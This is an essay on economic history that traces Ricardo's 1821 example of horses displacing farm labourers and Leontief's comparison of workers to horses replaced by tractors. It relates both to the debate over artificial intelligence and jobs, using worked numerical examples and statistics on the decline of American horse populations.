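# Horses and Workers: Ricardo's Example, Leontief's Analogy and Their Use in the AI Labour Debate

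## Ricardo's example: feeding horses in place of men

Economists have twice used horses to argue about what happens to workers when something else can do their work. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821), the English economist David Ricardo described a farmer who dismisses men and gives their food to horses. Around 1980 Wassily Leontief instead used the horse as an example of a worker being replaced, comparing the effect of computers on workers with that of tractors on horses. Writers on artificial intelligence and jobs now draw on both arguments. Ricardo's example is a single paragraph near the end of the chapter "On Machinery", and it depends on ideas from the rest of that chapter.

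### A change of mind

Ricardo, a stockbroker turned economist, published the *Principles* in 1817 and entered Parliament in 1819. For most of this period he thought labour-saving machines were good for everyone. He reasoned that goods would become cheaper, and that the capital that had paid the dismissed workers would still exist, so its owners would hire them to make something else. If a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and people wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs, but they would find others because, in his view, human wants have no limit. In a Commons speech of 1819 he denied that machines reduced employers' need for workers.

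In the third edition of the *Principles*, on sale in May 1821, Ricardo reversed his position on machinery. Piero Sraffa (1951), in *Editor’s Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, calls the new chapter the edition's "most revolutionary change". The reversal was awkward for Ricardo's friend J. R. McCulloch, also an economist. McCulloch had argued in January 1820 that machines could depress wages, Ricardo had written to correct him, and in March 1821 McCulloch had announced in print that he now agreed with Ricardo. In June he complained to Ricardo that "excess of candour" had done "a very serious injury to your favourite science", in a letter quoted in *The Ricardian System and the Industrial Revolution* (Fiaschi and Signorino, 2024).

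It is uncertain why Ricardo changed his mind. John Barton had argued in an 1817 pamphlet that machinery could hurt labourers, and the new chapter quotes him with approval, but Ricardo had rejected the argument when Barton first put it to him. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, therefore think that events influenced Ricardo more than his reading did. Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and their protests were reaching Parliament while Ricardo sat there. This evidence is circumstantial, and Acemoglu and Johnson concede that nobody has found exactly when he changed his mind. Sraffa's account, which is compatible with theirs, places a transitional stage in the autumn of 1820, when Ricardo was writing notes on a rival book by Thomas Malthus.

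### Gross and net produce

Ricardo traced his error to the assumption that a society's gross income rises whenever its net income does. Gross produce, or gross revenue, is everything a farm or country produces in a year, including what its workers consume. Net produce, or net revenue, is what landlords and capitalists keep after paying wages and other costs.

Ricardo tied employment and population to gross produce because he thought wages came out of it. An employer begins the year with a stock of food and necessaries, drawn from the previous year's gross produce, and hands it over to workers as the year goes on. If that stock shrinks, the employer can maintain fewer people, however high the employer's own income is. Ricardo called the result a redundant population, meaning more people than the available funds can employ.

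Ricardo's main example concerns a machine. A capitalist who farms and also manufactures necessaries has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in goods for paying workers. His profit is 10 per cent, so each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, of which he consumes £2,000 and keeps £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year he has half the men build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of food and necessaries. The capitalist is no poorer, since he still has £20,000 of capital and £2,000 of profit. But after consuming the £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages instead of £13,000.

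The capitalist does not have to restore the difference afterwards, because the machine and the smaller workforce need only produce £7,500 a year to replace the wages and yield the same £2,000 profit. Net produce stays at £2,000, but gross produce falls from £15,000 to £7,500. Ricardo concluded that the labourers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

### The horses

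Ricardo then gives the horse example as "one other case". A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them could support horses instead, and that the land would then yield a greater return, even after allowing for interest on the capital that buys the horses. The farmer makes the switch. Ricardo says that unless this raises the farm's income enough to employ the men as well as the horses, the population becomes redundant and the labourers' condition sinks.

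Ricardo opens this case by saying that net revenue, "and even" gross revenue, may rise while the demand for labour falls. This breaks the rule he had laid down a few pages earlier, that the power to employ labour depends on the gross produce. In the machine example men lose their jobs because the farm produces less, but here they can lose them even when it produces more, because the horses eat part of the crop.

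Modern economists would call labour, land, machines and animal power factors of production, the inputs a farm uses to produce its output. An input is a substitute for another if it takes over that input's work, and a complement if it makes that input more valuable. A horse can be a substitute for a man who digs with a spade and a complement to a ploughman who walks behind it. In Ricardo's example, horses are a substitute for fifty men and also need the land that fed the men. Some writers now see the same feature in AI systems' use of land and energy.

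The figures in this example are invented and are not Ricardo's. A farm produces 120 units of food. Its hundred men eat one unit each, and the farmer keeps the other 20. The farmer then replaces fifty of the men with horses that eat 50 units in total. Output rises to 130 units, and interest on the price of the horses comes to 5 units.

| | A hundred men | Fifty men and the horses |
|---|---|---|
| Gross produce | 120 | 130 |
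| Feed for the horses | 0 | 50 |
| Food left for people | 120 | 80 |
| Labourers' share | 100 | 50 |
| Interest | 0 | 5 |
| Farmer's share | 20 | 25 |

The farmer gains 5 units and the farm produces more than before, but the food left for people falls by a third, from 120 units to 80. Even if the farmer and the lender gave away all their food, 80 units would feed only eighty of the hundred labourers the farm used to support. For people to have 120 units again, output must rise from its original 120 to 170, because the horses eat 50. The farm could then feed a hundred men and the horses with 20 units left over, which is Ricardo's condition for nobody to become redundant.

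The farmer will switch long before that point. The horses' feed costs exactly what the dismissed men's wages did, so switching is profitable as soon as the extra output exceeds the interest of 5. If output rises by between 5 and 50, the farmer profits and the food available to people falls.

The same holds for other numbers. Let *g* be the gain in output, *h* the feed, *i* the interest and *w* the wages saved. The switch is profitable when *g* is greater than *h* + *i* − *w*. Food for people falls when *g* is less than *h*. The two thresholds differ because the farmer counts the food the men live on as a cost, just like oats.

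### What Ricardo conceded

Ricardo wrote that the displaced men could not go back to farm work, but that they might find places in manufactures or as menial servants if the horses raised the produce of the land. Elsewhere in the chapter, he argued that labourers should prefer a landlord who keeps retainers to one who buys furniture, carriages or horses. Either landlord's spending employs the people who produce what he buys, but the food and clothing bought by the first can also maintain servants. On the invented farm, the 30 units that go to the farmer and the lender could support up to thirty of the fifty men as servants, if the farmer and the lender chose to part with all of it.

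He also admitted that he had made the change artificially sudden. Real improvements come gradually, and they affect where people invest new savings more than they affect capital already in use. A higher net produce makes saving easier, and yearly savings would soon build a fund larger than the gross revenue first lost. Demand for labour would keep growing with capital, though more slowly.

Ricardo also did not want the state to discourage machinery. He argued that capital that could not earn its best return in England would go abroad. Using capital for machinery at home slows the growth in demand for labour, but sending it abroad removes all of that capital's demand for labour from the country. A country that refused machines while its neighbours used them would also trade at a disadvantage, exchanging goods that took two days' labour to make for goods that took one.

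One of the chapter's arguments applies poorly to horses. Ricardo thought that a growing population makes food more expensive, which raises wages and pushes employers towards machines, whose price does not rise with the price of food. This was why, in his view, England had more reason to mechanise than America. Fiaschi and Signorino point out that British real wages hardly rose in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, and suggest that falling machine prices, rather than rising wages, encouraged mechanisation. Unlike machines, horses eat oats and hay, so whatever makes men expensive to feed is likely to make horses expensive to feed too. Scarce food therefore gives a farmer less reason to buy horses than to buy machines.

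### Senior's "animated machines"

In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, the Oxford economist Nassau Senior (1830) accepted the horse case but thought the machine case had almost no practical importance. He reworked Ricardo's machine example in numbers of men instead of sums of money. He blamed the loss on the expense of building the machine, and insisted that the machine's productive power was the benefit to set against that expense. He knew of no recorded instance in which inanimate machinery had reduced a country's total annual produce. British manufacturers had used less than 100,000 pounds of cotton wool a year before the spinning jenny, and by 1830 they were using 190 million.

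Senior thought that only horses and working cattle, which he called "animated machines", could consume more of the labourers' goods than they produced. In his example, twenty men on a farm grow enough for themselves and for six others who work for the farmer's own benefit. Five horses eat as much as eight men and do the work of ten, so ten men can leave the fields without reducing the crop. After the horses have eaten, enough remains for the ten men still on the farm and for eight in the farmer's personal employment, two more than before. The fund for labourers, however, has fallen from twenty-six men's wages to eighteen.

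Output does not rise in this version. The switch is profitable because the horses eat less than the ten men whose work they do.

Senior believed that this was happening in Ireland and causing much of the distress there. Landowners had once let families subdivide the land because they wanted dependants, who gave them rank and followed them to war, but now they wanted rent. Five hundred acres that barely fed fifty families might become a single farm with ten families and ten horses, growing food for only thirty families. Senior offered this as an illustration, without figures from actual Irish estates. He expected the misery to be short, because better farming would soon raise even the gross produce, and he thought the ultimate effects were always beneficial.

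### Would falling wages bring the men back?

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, writing at the start of the twentieth century, disputed Ricardo's claim that machinery could reduce the gross produce. Ricardo's analysis ended with the men's dismissal. Wicksell argued that the dismissed men would then compete for work and wages would fall. Older, more labour-intensive methods would become profitable again, and employers would hire the men to work with them.

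In Wicksell's illustration, ten equal estates each employ a hundred labourers at 500 shillings a year and have a gross product worth 100,000 shillings. One estate adopts a method that needs only fifty men and yields 77,500 shillings, which raises its profit but lowers its output. The other nine estates then hire five of the dismissed men each, the first estate rehires the remaining five, and wages settle at 450 shillings. Total output ends at 1,001,500 shillings, slightly above the original million. By then the old and new methods are equally profitable, so no other owner has a reason to change. Wicksell concluded that Ricardo was right about the harm to wages but that output would not fall as he had claimed.

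This reply concerns the machine case. Wicksell mentioned draught animals only as another means of saving labour, and Ricardo's horse passage does not depend on a fall in gross produce. But the same mechanism applies to horses. Suppose wages on the invented farm drop from 1 unit to 0.9. A hundred men now cost 90 units and leave the farmer 30 out of 120. Fifty men and the horses cost 45 in wages, 50 in feed and 5 in interest, which also leaves 30 out of 130. At any lower wage the farmer does better with the hundred men, and all 120 units go to people again.

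But a man on this farm eats one unit. If that is the least he can live on, the wage cannot stay at 0.9 unless somebody makes up the difference. Wicksell answered this objection too, arguing that poor relief could allow wages to stay below subsistence indefinitely, as it had in much of England around 1800.

Ricardo assumed instead that the number of labourers adjusts until the wage returns to subsistence. On that assumption, Samuelson's *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988) found the chapter's reasoning correct. Population falls, and total wages fall by more than rent and interest rise, so gross product drops. The paper uses an example with robots to show that an invention worth adopting can reduce total output. Wicksell had believed that Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, rules this out.

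In Samuelson's version, no one is unemployed because the labour market clears with a smaller population. *Professor Samuelson on Sraffa and the classical economists* (2007) rejects this as a "highly questionable" interpretation of the chapter, because Ricardo's theory of wages allows unemployment to persist under normal competition. The exchange is about machinery, but its central assumption of a floor under wages also matters for the horse example, since that floor would stop the dismissed men from underbidding the horses.

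### Reconstructing the examples

Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, asked what else must be true for Ricardo's numbers to work. They found one set of conditions that exactly fits the case of the £20,000 capitalist. There are three grades of land, and the machine can be used only on the middle grade. The worst land in cultivation sets the rate of profit, and since nothing changes there, the rate stays at 10 per cent while employment, measured in units of the yearly wage, falls from 13,000 to 5,500. Any extra corn the machine yields goes to the landlords as rent.

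The outcome then depends on what the landlords buy. If they spend the extra rent on a luxury that labour alone produces, total employment is at least as high as before once the extra corn reaches 8,250 units. If the luxury also needs fixed capital, far more extra corn is needed. Salvadori and Freni (2019), in *Ricardo on machinery*, find the same loss of employment in a different case, where the machine makes a good that is not used to produce necessaries. They connect this case with Ricardo's second machine example, about a clothier.

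Freni and Salvadori spend about a page on the horses, which they read as a historical case. They say that employment fell for a while and that the work that later appeared outside agriculture did not result from the switch to horses, but they cite no employment figures for either claim. They add that in a growing economy the same displacement would cause only a temporary dip in growth and leave some people between jobs. They treat the horse as fixed capital that wears out, with results similar to the machine's. They build a table of inputs and outputs for the machine but not for the horse, so the horses' feed never enters their calculations.

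## Leontief's analogy: workers as horses displaced by tractors

In Wassily Leontief's comparison, the horses lose their work, unlike in Ricardo's example. Leontief (1905–1999) grew up in St Petersburg and spent most of his career at Harvard. He is best known for input-output analysis, which uses a table to show how much each industry uses of every other industry's products. According to Econlib, an economist can use such a table to estimate how much more leather, labour and machinery it would take to make 10 per cent more shoes. He won the Nobel Prize in economics for the method in 1973.

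Leontief was writing about automation by September 1952, when Scientific American (1952) published his article "Machines and Man". *More than programming?* (2023) describes it as somewhat optimistic, because he thought changes in the working week and income distribution would let the economy adapt. His comparison of workers to horses comes from gloomier texts he published between 1979 and 1983.

### Output per horse

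Leontief first used horses to criticise labour productivity as a statistic. It is total output divided by the number of workers, or by the hours they work, and people usually take a rise in it as good news for labour. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), an article based on his testimony to a committee of Congress, he worked out the same ratio for farm horses in the years when tractors were replacing them. If the harvest stays constant while the number of horses falls, output per horse rises, and output per tractor falls because the number of tractors is growing.

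Some invented figures show the effect. A district harvests 1,000 tons a year, and one tractor does the work of ten horses.

| Horses | Tractors | Tons per horse | Tons per tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | – |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 200 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 111 |
| 0 | 10 | – | 100 |

Each of the ten remaining horses does no more work than each of the original hundred did. Output per horse is ten times higher only because it is calculated by dividing the whole harvest by the number of horses, even though tractors now produce nine-tenths of that harvest.

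A farmer deciding whether to keep a horse cares about its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. If the harvest is fixed, the horse is worth the tractor costs it saves. Suppose a horse replaces a tenth of a tractor. If a tractor costs 200 a year to own and run, the horse saves 20. If better tractors cost only 120, the same horse saves 12. Its value to the farmer has fallen by 40 per cent while the statistic has been rising.

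Leontief thought labour productivity could mislead in the same way. Handling a million long-distance calls took several thousand switchboard operators around 1950 and a few dozen by 1979. Calls per operator would keep rising as the telephone company dismissed more operators, and would become infinite when it dismissed the last one.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson repeats the point about infinite productivity in *The Turing Trap* (2022), but adds that the ratio also rises when machines make workers more capable instead of replacing them. He thinks making workers more capable has been far more important for most of the past two centuries. Labour productivity can therefore rise in either case, so one has to look at wages and employment to tell which is happening.

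Leontief did not think machines had harmed workers in the past. Between 1870 and the mid-1940s, the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours to 42, while pay rose. Families were taking part of their higher income as leisure, which withdrew millions of hours from the labour market. He treated this as a voluntary form of technological unemployment, which occurs when machines replace workers faster than other work absorbs them. But the week then stopped getting shorter, and in 1977 it was still 41.8 hours after adjustment for holidays. Labour-saving machines kept arriving, and Leontief expected the next phase of technological unemployment to be involuntary.

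Leontief doubted that investment would create enough new jobs. He roughly estimated that adding one job had taken $10,000 of investment twenty years earlier, took $20,000 in 1979, and would take at least $50,000 twenty years later. Faster investment would also bring in labour-saving machines faster. One of his researchers had just visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty men per shift.

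Leontief also limited the comparison in the 1979 article, writing that "human beings are not horses". People can reason, and in a democracy they can vote. He thought that the market would no longer shorten the working week by itself, but that voters could get their government to do it. He was not claiming here that displaced workers would find other jobs.

### The Iowa farm

Leontief returned to the subject in *The Distribution of Work and Income*, published in Scientific American in September 1982. The economist Timothy Taylor, who reprints long extracts on his blog, Conversable Economist, notes that the essay opens with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Leontief then argues that the good outcome of that episode might not be repeated, because earlier machines had replaced human muscle, while computers were taking over the work of the nervous system.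 They were starting with simple mental tasks and moving on to harder ones, in offices as well as factories.

The difference matters because wages had risen as employers competed for workers with mental skill. As Leontief argued a year later, somebody had to control and guide the powerful new machines, and this required more and more of that skill. Machinery thus substituted for workers' muscles and complemented their minds. If computers substitute for the mind as well, competition could start to push wages down instead of up.

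Leontief expected output to keep growing, so the problem would be how workers would get an income. He wrote that Adam and Eve lived well in Paradise without working, but that people who depend on wages would starve there because nobody would need to hire them.

His example of how to avoid this was a prosperous farm in Iowa. In the early 1930s the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses, perhaps a tractor and some simple implements. Nearly all their income was in effect wages for their own labour. By 1982 the farm was fully mechanised and the family worked much shorter hours. At the going hourly rate, their labour earned little more than it had fifty years before, and possibly less. They were nevertheless far better off because they owned the machinery, and so received the income that had shifted from labour to capital.

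The second half of the story does not mention the horses. Tractors reduced the need for the family's labour as well as the horses', but the family came out ahead because it owned the tractors. On this account, a factory worker with no shares in the factory is closer to the horse than to the farmer.

Taylor objects that Leontief picked a family that stayed in farming. Agriculture employed 25 to 30 per cent of American workers in the early 1930s and 2 to 3 per cent in 1982, so about nine in ten of the family's neighbours had left it. For them the change was neither smooth nor painless, though Leontief had described it as both. This is a good objection, but it weakens the example more than the proposal he drew from it. He wanted the government to do for wage-earners what ownership had done for the farm family, by transferring to them part of other people's income.

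### Oats and votes

Leontief's best-known statement of the political part of the analogy appeared in the newsletter *Bottom Line Personal* on 30 April 1983. In the passage, which Taylor quotes, Leontief wrote that a farmer could not put off buying a tractor by giving his horses fewer oats, so he got rid of the horses, and that this caused no political trouble "since horses don't vote".

Leontief gave the full argument about oats the same year, in a chapter for a National Academy of Engineering symposium that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He conceded that cheaper labour can delay its replacement by machines, just as smaller rations could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors. But he argued that the delay is temporary, because tractors can improve without limit while a horse's rations can't be cut to nothing. He thought there was even less room to cut people's wages.

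Suppose a horse's upkeep on the invented farm, the cost of keeping it alive and able to work, is 15 a year. When a tractor costs 200, the horse saves 20 and is worth keeping. When a tractor costs 120, the horse saves only 12, and the farmer will keep it only if he can cut its upkeep below 12. If no horse can work on less than 10, the farmer will not want a horse at any ration once a tractor costs less than 100.

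This is also a reply to Wicksell's argument that falling wages would bring dismissed workers back into work, though Leontief did not name him. Wicksell considered a single invention with a fixed cost, whereas Leontief's machines keep getting cheaper, so wages would have to keep falling for workers to stay employed.

Leontief did not expect the growth of services to solve the problem either. As people get richer they spend more of their income on services, and he accepted that this "lateral shift" was creating jobs. But employment figures show only the net effect of that shift and of displacement by computers. Computers were replacing mental work in services even faster than in the old industries, and the shift must slow once services make up 70 or 90 per cent of output. He thought displacement would then outweigh job creation.

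The market would therefore deal with surplus workers as efficiently as it had dealt with horses. If horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, Leontief wrote, the outcome would have been very different. The country could easily have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture, and Congress might have paid for it if someone had declared it necessary for national defence.

Leontief's serious proposal had two parts. The first was to share out the remaining work through shorter days and weeks, longer holidays, earlier retirement and more years of schooling. The second was for the state to supplement wages, as it already supplemented incomes through Social Security, unemployment insurance and Medicare. Leontief wanted the wage itself to keep reflecting what labour was worth to an employer, because employers who had to raise hourly wages to make up for the shorter hours would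 buy machines sooner. The supplement resembles Wicksell's use of poor relief, but on a much larger scale and for people who still have jobs. In *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income* (1983), an article for *Population and Development Review*, Leontief recommended Swedish-style income policies for rich countries. Poorer countries, which can seldom manage direct transfers well, would need public works instead.

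Leontief allowed one economic difference between people and horses. In the symposium chapter, he wrote that creative imagination was the only human faculty that seemed irreplaceable. But he thought the imagination of only a few outstanding people had much value to others, so it would not keep most people employed. He hoped it would make leisure more rewarding for everyone else.

### The wording of the famous sentence

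The most quoted sentence comes from this symposium chapter, "National Perspective", and circulates in two versions. In the version Fabius Maximus reprints, Leontief writes that humans' role as "the most important factor of production is bound to diminish", just as that of farm horses "was first diminished and then eliminated" when tractors came in. The website For Work / Against Work, a collection of quotations about labour, quotes him as writing that "man's role as the most important factor in the production process will decrease", as the role of horses did until tractors had replaced them all.

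The first version is almost certainly the original. It appears in the reprinted chapter, between a remark about workers who follow specific instructions and another about horses, and the second version appears nowhere in that text. The second may be a paraphrase, or a translation that someone turned back into English. The website gives the page as 3, which is plausible for either wording. In the National Research Council's symposium volume, *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), Leontief's chapter follows an introduction on pages 1 and 2, and the sentence comes about 350 words into the chapter.

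A shorter form, "Humans could go the way of horses", is now more familiar than either. The *Fortune* article *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* (Edwards, 2026) explains it as the 1983 sentence shortened over the years. That explanation may be incomplete, because *The New Economy* (Alexander, 1983), *Time* magazine's cover story of 30 May that year, quotes Leontief using nearly the same words, with "will" instead of "could": "Human workers will go the way of the horse." A former French finance minister told *Time* in reply that "People can adjust, unless they're asses."

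Some writers date the analogy much earlier. The LessWrong post *learning more from horse employment history* places it in 1966 but cites no text from that year. Leontief's first volume of collected essays came out in 1966, which might explain the date. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo connect the horses with Leontief's prediction that labour would become "less and less important". They date these words to 1952 in *The race between machines and humans*, but say in their academic paper *The Race Between Man and Machine* that they come from an interview. The words would also be an odd fit with the fairly hopeful article that Leontief published in 1952. The 1979 article remains the earliest text in which the comparison can be read in his own words.

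### Ricardo, Mill and Kiel

Leontief may have known Ricardo's horse example, but there is no good evidence that he based his own analogy on it. His 1979 article never mentions Ricardo. Instead, Leontief writes that John Stuart Mill initially argued that displaced workers would find equally good jobs, but later admitted that machinery could reduce the total demand for labour. Ricardo changed his mind in a very similar way between 1819 and 1821. Leontief might have confused the two men, though this is a guess.

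Leontief had opportunities to learn about Ricardo's chapter. Between 1927 and 1931 he worked at the Institute of World Economics in Kiel, where several colleagues studied how technical progress affects employment. One of them, Hans Neisser, examined Wicksell's criticism of Ricardo in a 1932 paper. Alfred Kähler, a doctoral student attached to the group, wrote his dissertation on the displacement of labour by machinery. Gehrke (1998) writes in *Alfred Kähler’s Die Theorie der Arbeiterfreisetzung durch die Maschine* that Kähler deliberately built on Ricardo's approach and used what amounts to an early input-output model, but did not cite Leontief's dissertation.

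Hagemann, in *Leontief and his German period* (2021), sees roots of Leontief's later work on automation in these years, but adds that Leontief did not work on the question in Kiel. The connection concerns machinery, and nobody in Hagemann's account mentions horses. Ricardo and Leontief both denied that a worker who loses one job must find another, and in both their arguments the cost of food helps determine who works. But Leontief, born in 1905, had seen tractors and cars replace horses in his own lifetime, so he could have thought of the comparison without Ricardo's example of 1821.

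### The forecast and the record

Leontief used his own method to test his fears. In *The future impact of automation on workers* (1986), he and Faye Duchin, a colleague at New York University, projected how automation would affect the American economy up to 2000. Their model divided the economy into 89 sectors and the workforce into 53 occupations, and they looked most closely at manufacturing, office work, education and health care.

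Gehrke explains the calculation. For each year the model first finds the output of every sector, written *x*(*t*). Leontief and Duchin supplied household consumption, government consumption and exports from outside the model, while the model itself worked out how much each sector had to invest. A second table, *L*(*t*), holds the number of workers in each occupation that a sector needs per unit of output. Multiplying the two gives employment by occupation:

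*e*(*t*) = *L*(*t*)*x*(*t*)

In a hypothetical case, if computers cut the number of clerks an insurer needs per unit of output from ten to six, the insurer must sell two-thirds more insurance to keep all its clerks. The investment side includes the people who build the computers. Leontief and Duchin compared a baseline scenario, in which technology stopped changing after 1980, with three others that varied the speed of technical change or the growth of demand.

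Leontief and Duchin's conclusion was much milder than Leontief's remarks to *Time*. According to the publisher's summary of their work, automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, although this depended on how the economy adjusted. Their model also could not test the argument about oats. As Gehrke points out, it had no prices, so wages could not fall, employers could not choose between a worker and a machine by cost, and the model could not show who would receive the income.

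Mass unemployment had not arrived by 2000. When the *Scientific American* essay appeared, more than 10 per cent of the American workforce was unemployed, and Leontief saw a chronic rise from one business cycle to the next. That rise did not continue. Taylor notes that the rate was 5.5 per cent or less in the late 1980s, the mid-1990s, the mid-2000s and again from February 2015. By 2019, according to *learning more from horse employment history*, unemployment was at its lowest since the 1960s. It rose sharply in the spring of 2020, but the cause was a pandemic.

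Leontief thought workers might keep their jobs for a time by accepting less pay, so low unemployment alone does not quite settle whether his forecast was right. The evidence on wages is less clear. According to the LessWrong post, median real wages have not fallen as he feared, but they have not risen much above their 1979 level either. Leontief also expected labour's share of national income to shrink, and Brynjolfsson wrote in 2022 that there was growing evidence of this. Taylor thinks Leontief was wrong about unemployment but right about inequality, because low-skilled workers' opportunities did diminish.

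Taylor argues that part of Leontief's forecast failed because Leontief said very little about new products. If technology only made the goods of 1982 more cheaply, people could work far fewer hours. But people also want things that did not exist in 1982, and others find work making them. Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong rely on the same mechanism in a forecast that Edwards reported in January 2026. They estimate that AI could automate 25 per cent of American work hours and will displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs while firms adopt it. Because they expect new occupations to appear, they put the peak rise in unemployment at only about 0.6 percentage points, or one million people.

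## How horses lost their work

Taylor credits new products with keeping people in work after 1982, and new kinds of hauling kept horses in work through most of the nineteenth century. Canals and railways took over work that horses had done, yet the number of horses in Britain and the United States kept rising until the early twentieth century. That number collapsed only when one kind of engine could do nearly all the work horses did.

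### Canals and railways

Canals let each horse move far more goods. According to the London Canal Museum's *18th century goods transport*, a packhorse carried about 180 kg and a horse with a cart could pull at most 2 tonnes, but one horse could tow a boat carrying 50 tonnes. The Canal & River Trust, the charity that runs many of Britain's canals, puts the gain over a cart on old-fashioned roads higher, at almost 50 times, presumably because few carts on such roads carried a full load.

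Cheaper transport by canal led people to send more goods. Had the amount of freight stayed the same, most carriers' horses would probably have lost their work. If one horse on the towpath does the work of 25 on the road, freight must grow 25-fold before the towpath needs as many horses as the road did. It is hard to say whether freight on the canal routes grew that much, but road carriers' business kept growing across England as the canals spread, and goods still had to get to and from the water.

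Railways were a more direct threat. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and the new railway had reduced this to one by 1833. A coach owner predicted "annihilation" in 1831, which was about right for long-distance coaching. But the railways still depended on horses. The historian F. M. L. Thompson wrote that without carts and carriages they "would have been like stranded whales". Trains stopped at stations, and horses had to carry passengers and parcels the rest of the way.

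Suppose horses haul a load 100 miles by road. If the load goes by rail instead, they haul it 3 miles to one station and 2 miles from the other, so each load needs 95 per cent less horse haulage. If the railway carries more than 20 times as many loads as the road did, horses have more work than before. Trains were thus a substitute for horses over long distances and a complement to them over short ones.

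Thompson's remark appears in *horse drawn society* (2008), a history blog post. The post also reports that the London and South Western Railway paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type in 1872. It says the number of heavy private carriages in Britain grew from 30,000 in 1840 to 120,000 in 1870. London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, according to the website The Victorian Web. In *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) treats the huge horse-drawn city of 1900 as something new rather than a relic of the time before machines. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, says the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901.

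### The American collapse

*The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby 2007) puts the number of horses and mules in the United States at 21.5 million in 1900 and 26.5 million in 1915. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), a study of how tractors spread, puts the peak on farms at 26.7 million in 1918. For 1910, the Victorian Web gives 27.5 million and Kilby gives 24.0 million. The difference is almost exactly the 3.45 million horses that Olmstead and Rhode say were kept outside farms that year, so Kilby's series probably leaves those out.

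By 1960 about 3.1 million horses and mules were left, 88 per cent fewer than in 1915. USDA's *Horses and Mules* gives a slightly lower official count of 2,955,256 for late 1959. The table sets Kilby's figures beside Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of tractors' share of pulling power on farms.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | – |
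| 1910 | 24.0 | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

The change was much faster in towns and mines than on farms. The number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and about 380,000 in 1925, a drop of 89 per cent in fifteen years. A drop of that size took about forty years on farms.

In 1940, more than twenty years after the peak, 53.0 per cent of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Another 18.6 per cent had both, and only 4.5 per cent had a tractor and no animals. The remaining 23.9 per cent had neither, and many of these probably hired a contractor with a tractor. Tractors could supply most of the pulling power by then because each was much stronger than a horse and the larger farms had bought them first.

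Olmstead and Rhode think these figures make the change look slower than it was. Horses live for many years, so their number reflects decisions breeders made years earlier. To see what breeders expected, they divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing one. They call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which compares an asset's market price with the cost of replacing it. When the ratio fell permanently by 10 per cent, the number of foals relative to the herd fell by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. From the mid-1920s, except in the worst of the Depression, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of new investment in farm power. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing half the foals needed to maintain the herd. The average working animal was about 9 years old in 1923 and over 12 in 1935.

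The number of horses fell largely because old horses died and were not replaced. Farmers did not usually send a horse to slaughter when they bought a tractor. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a Department of Agriculture report, found that federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 per cent of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940. By 1956 the share was 49 per cent, and most of the meat went to feed dogs and cats.

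Counting horses also overstates how much work they still had. In 1956 about 15 per cent of the remaining animals did no farm work apart from some riding. About two-thirds of the farms that worked their animals used them on fewer than ten days in the year.

### One task at a time

Early tractors could replace horses at only a few tasks. According to Steckel and White's *Engines of Growth* (2012), the first commercial models, sold from 1902, weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. They could plough, harrow and drive a threshing machine by a belt, but not weed between rows of growing maize or cotton. A farmer who bought one still needed horses for weeding, and since he had to feed them all year, he had good reason to use them for other jobs too.

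Manufacturers removed these limits over about twenty years. Ford's small, mass-produced Fordson came out in 1917. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 could drive between rows of growing crops and power the implement it was pulling. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors useful for hauling and let them travel between scattered fields. By 1938, 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall made up 38 per cent of sales in 1935 and 85 per cent in 1940. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

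Their statistical analysis of state data from 1920 to 1959 fits this account. Larger farms explain about 8 per cent of the spread of tractors, and cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages explain another 22 per cent. Most of the rest appears as an effect of time, which includes both better tractors and farmers learning about them, so the analysis cannot isolate the contribution of the improvements.

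### What a horse had to earn

Let *v* be the value of a horse's marginal product over a year, *f* the cost of its feed and *c* the cost of the rest of its upkeep, including stabling, harness, veterinary care and the time somebody spends looking after it. The horse is worth keeping only if

*v* ≥ *f* + *c*

Cheaper and better tractors lowered *v*, but they also lowered *f*. According to a government study that Steckel and White use, a working horse ate about 49 bushels of oats, 31 bushels of maize and nearly 5,000 pounds of hay a year, in addition to six months' grazing. Growing this feed took about three acres of cropland per horse. The country's horses and mules took up 93 million acres in 1915, but only 5 million by 1960. This reversed the change in Ricardo's example, where a farmer gives horses the food that had supported men, because land that had fed horses could again grow food and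 fibre for people. Crop prices fell as a result, and hay cost about half as much in 1930 as in 1910.

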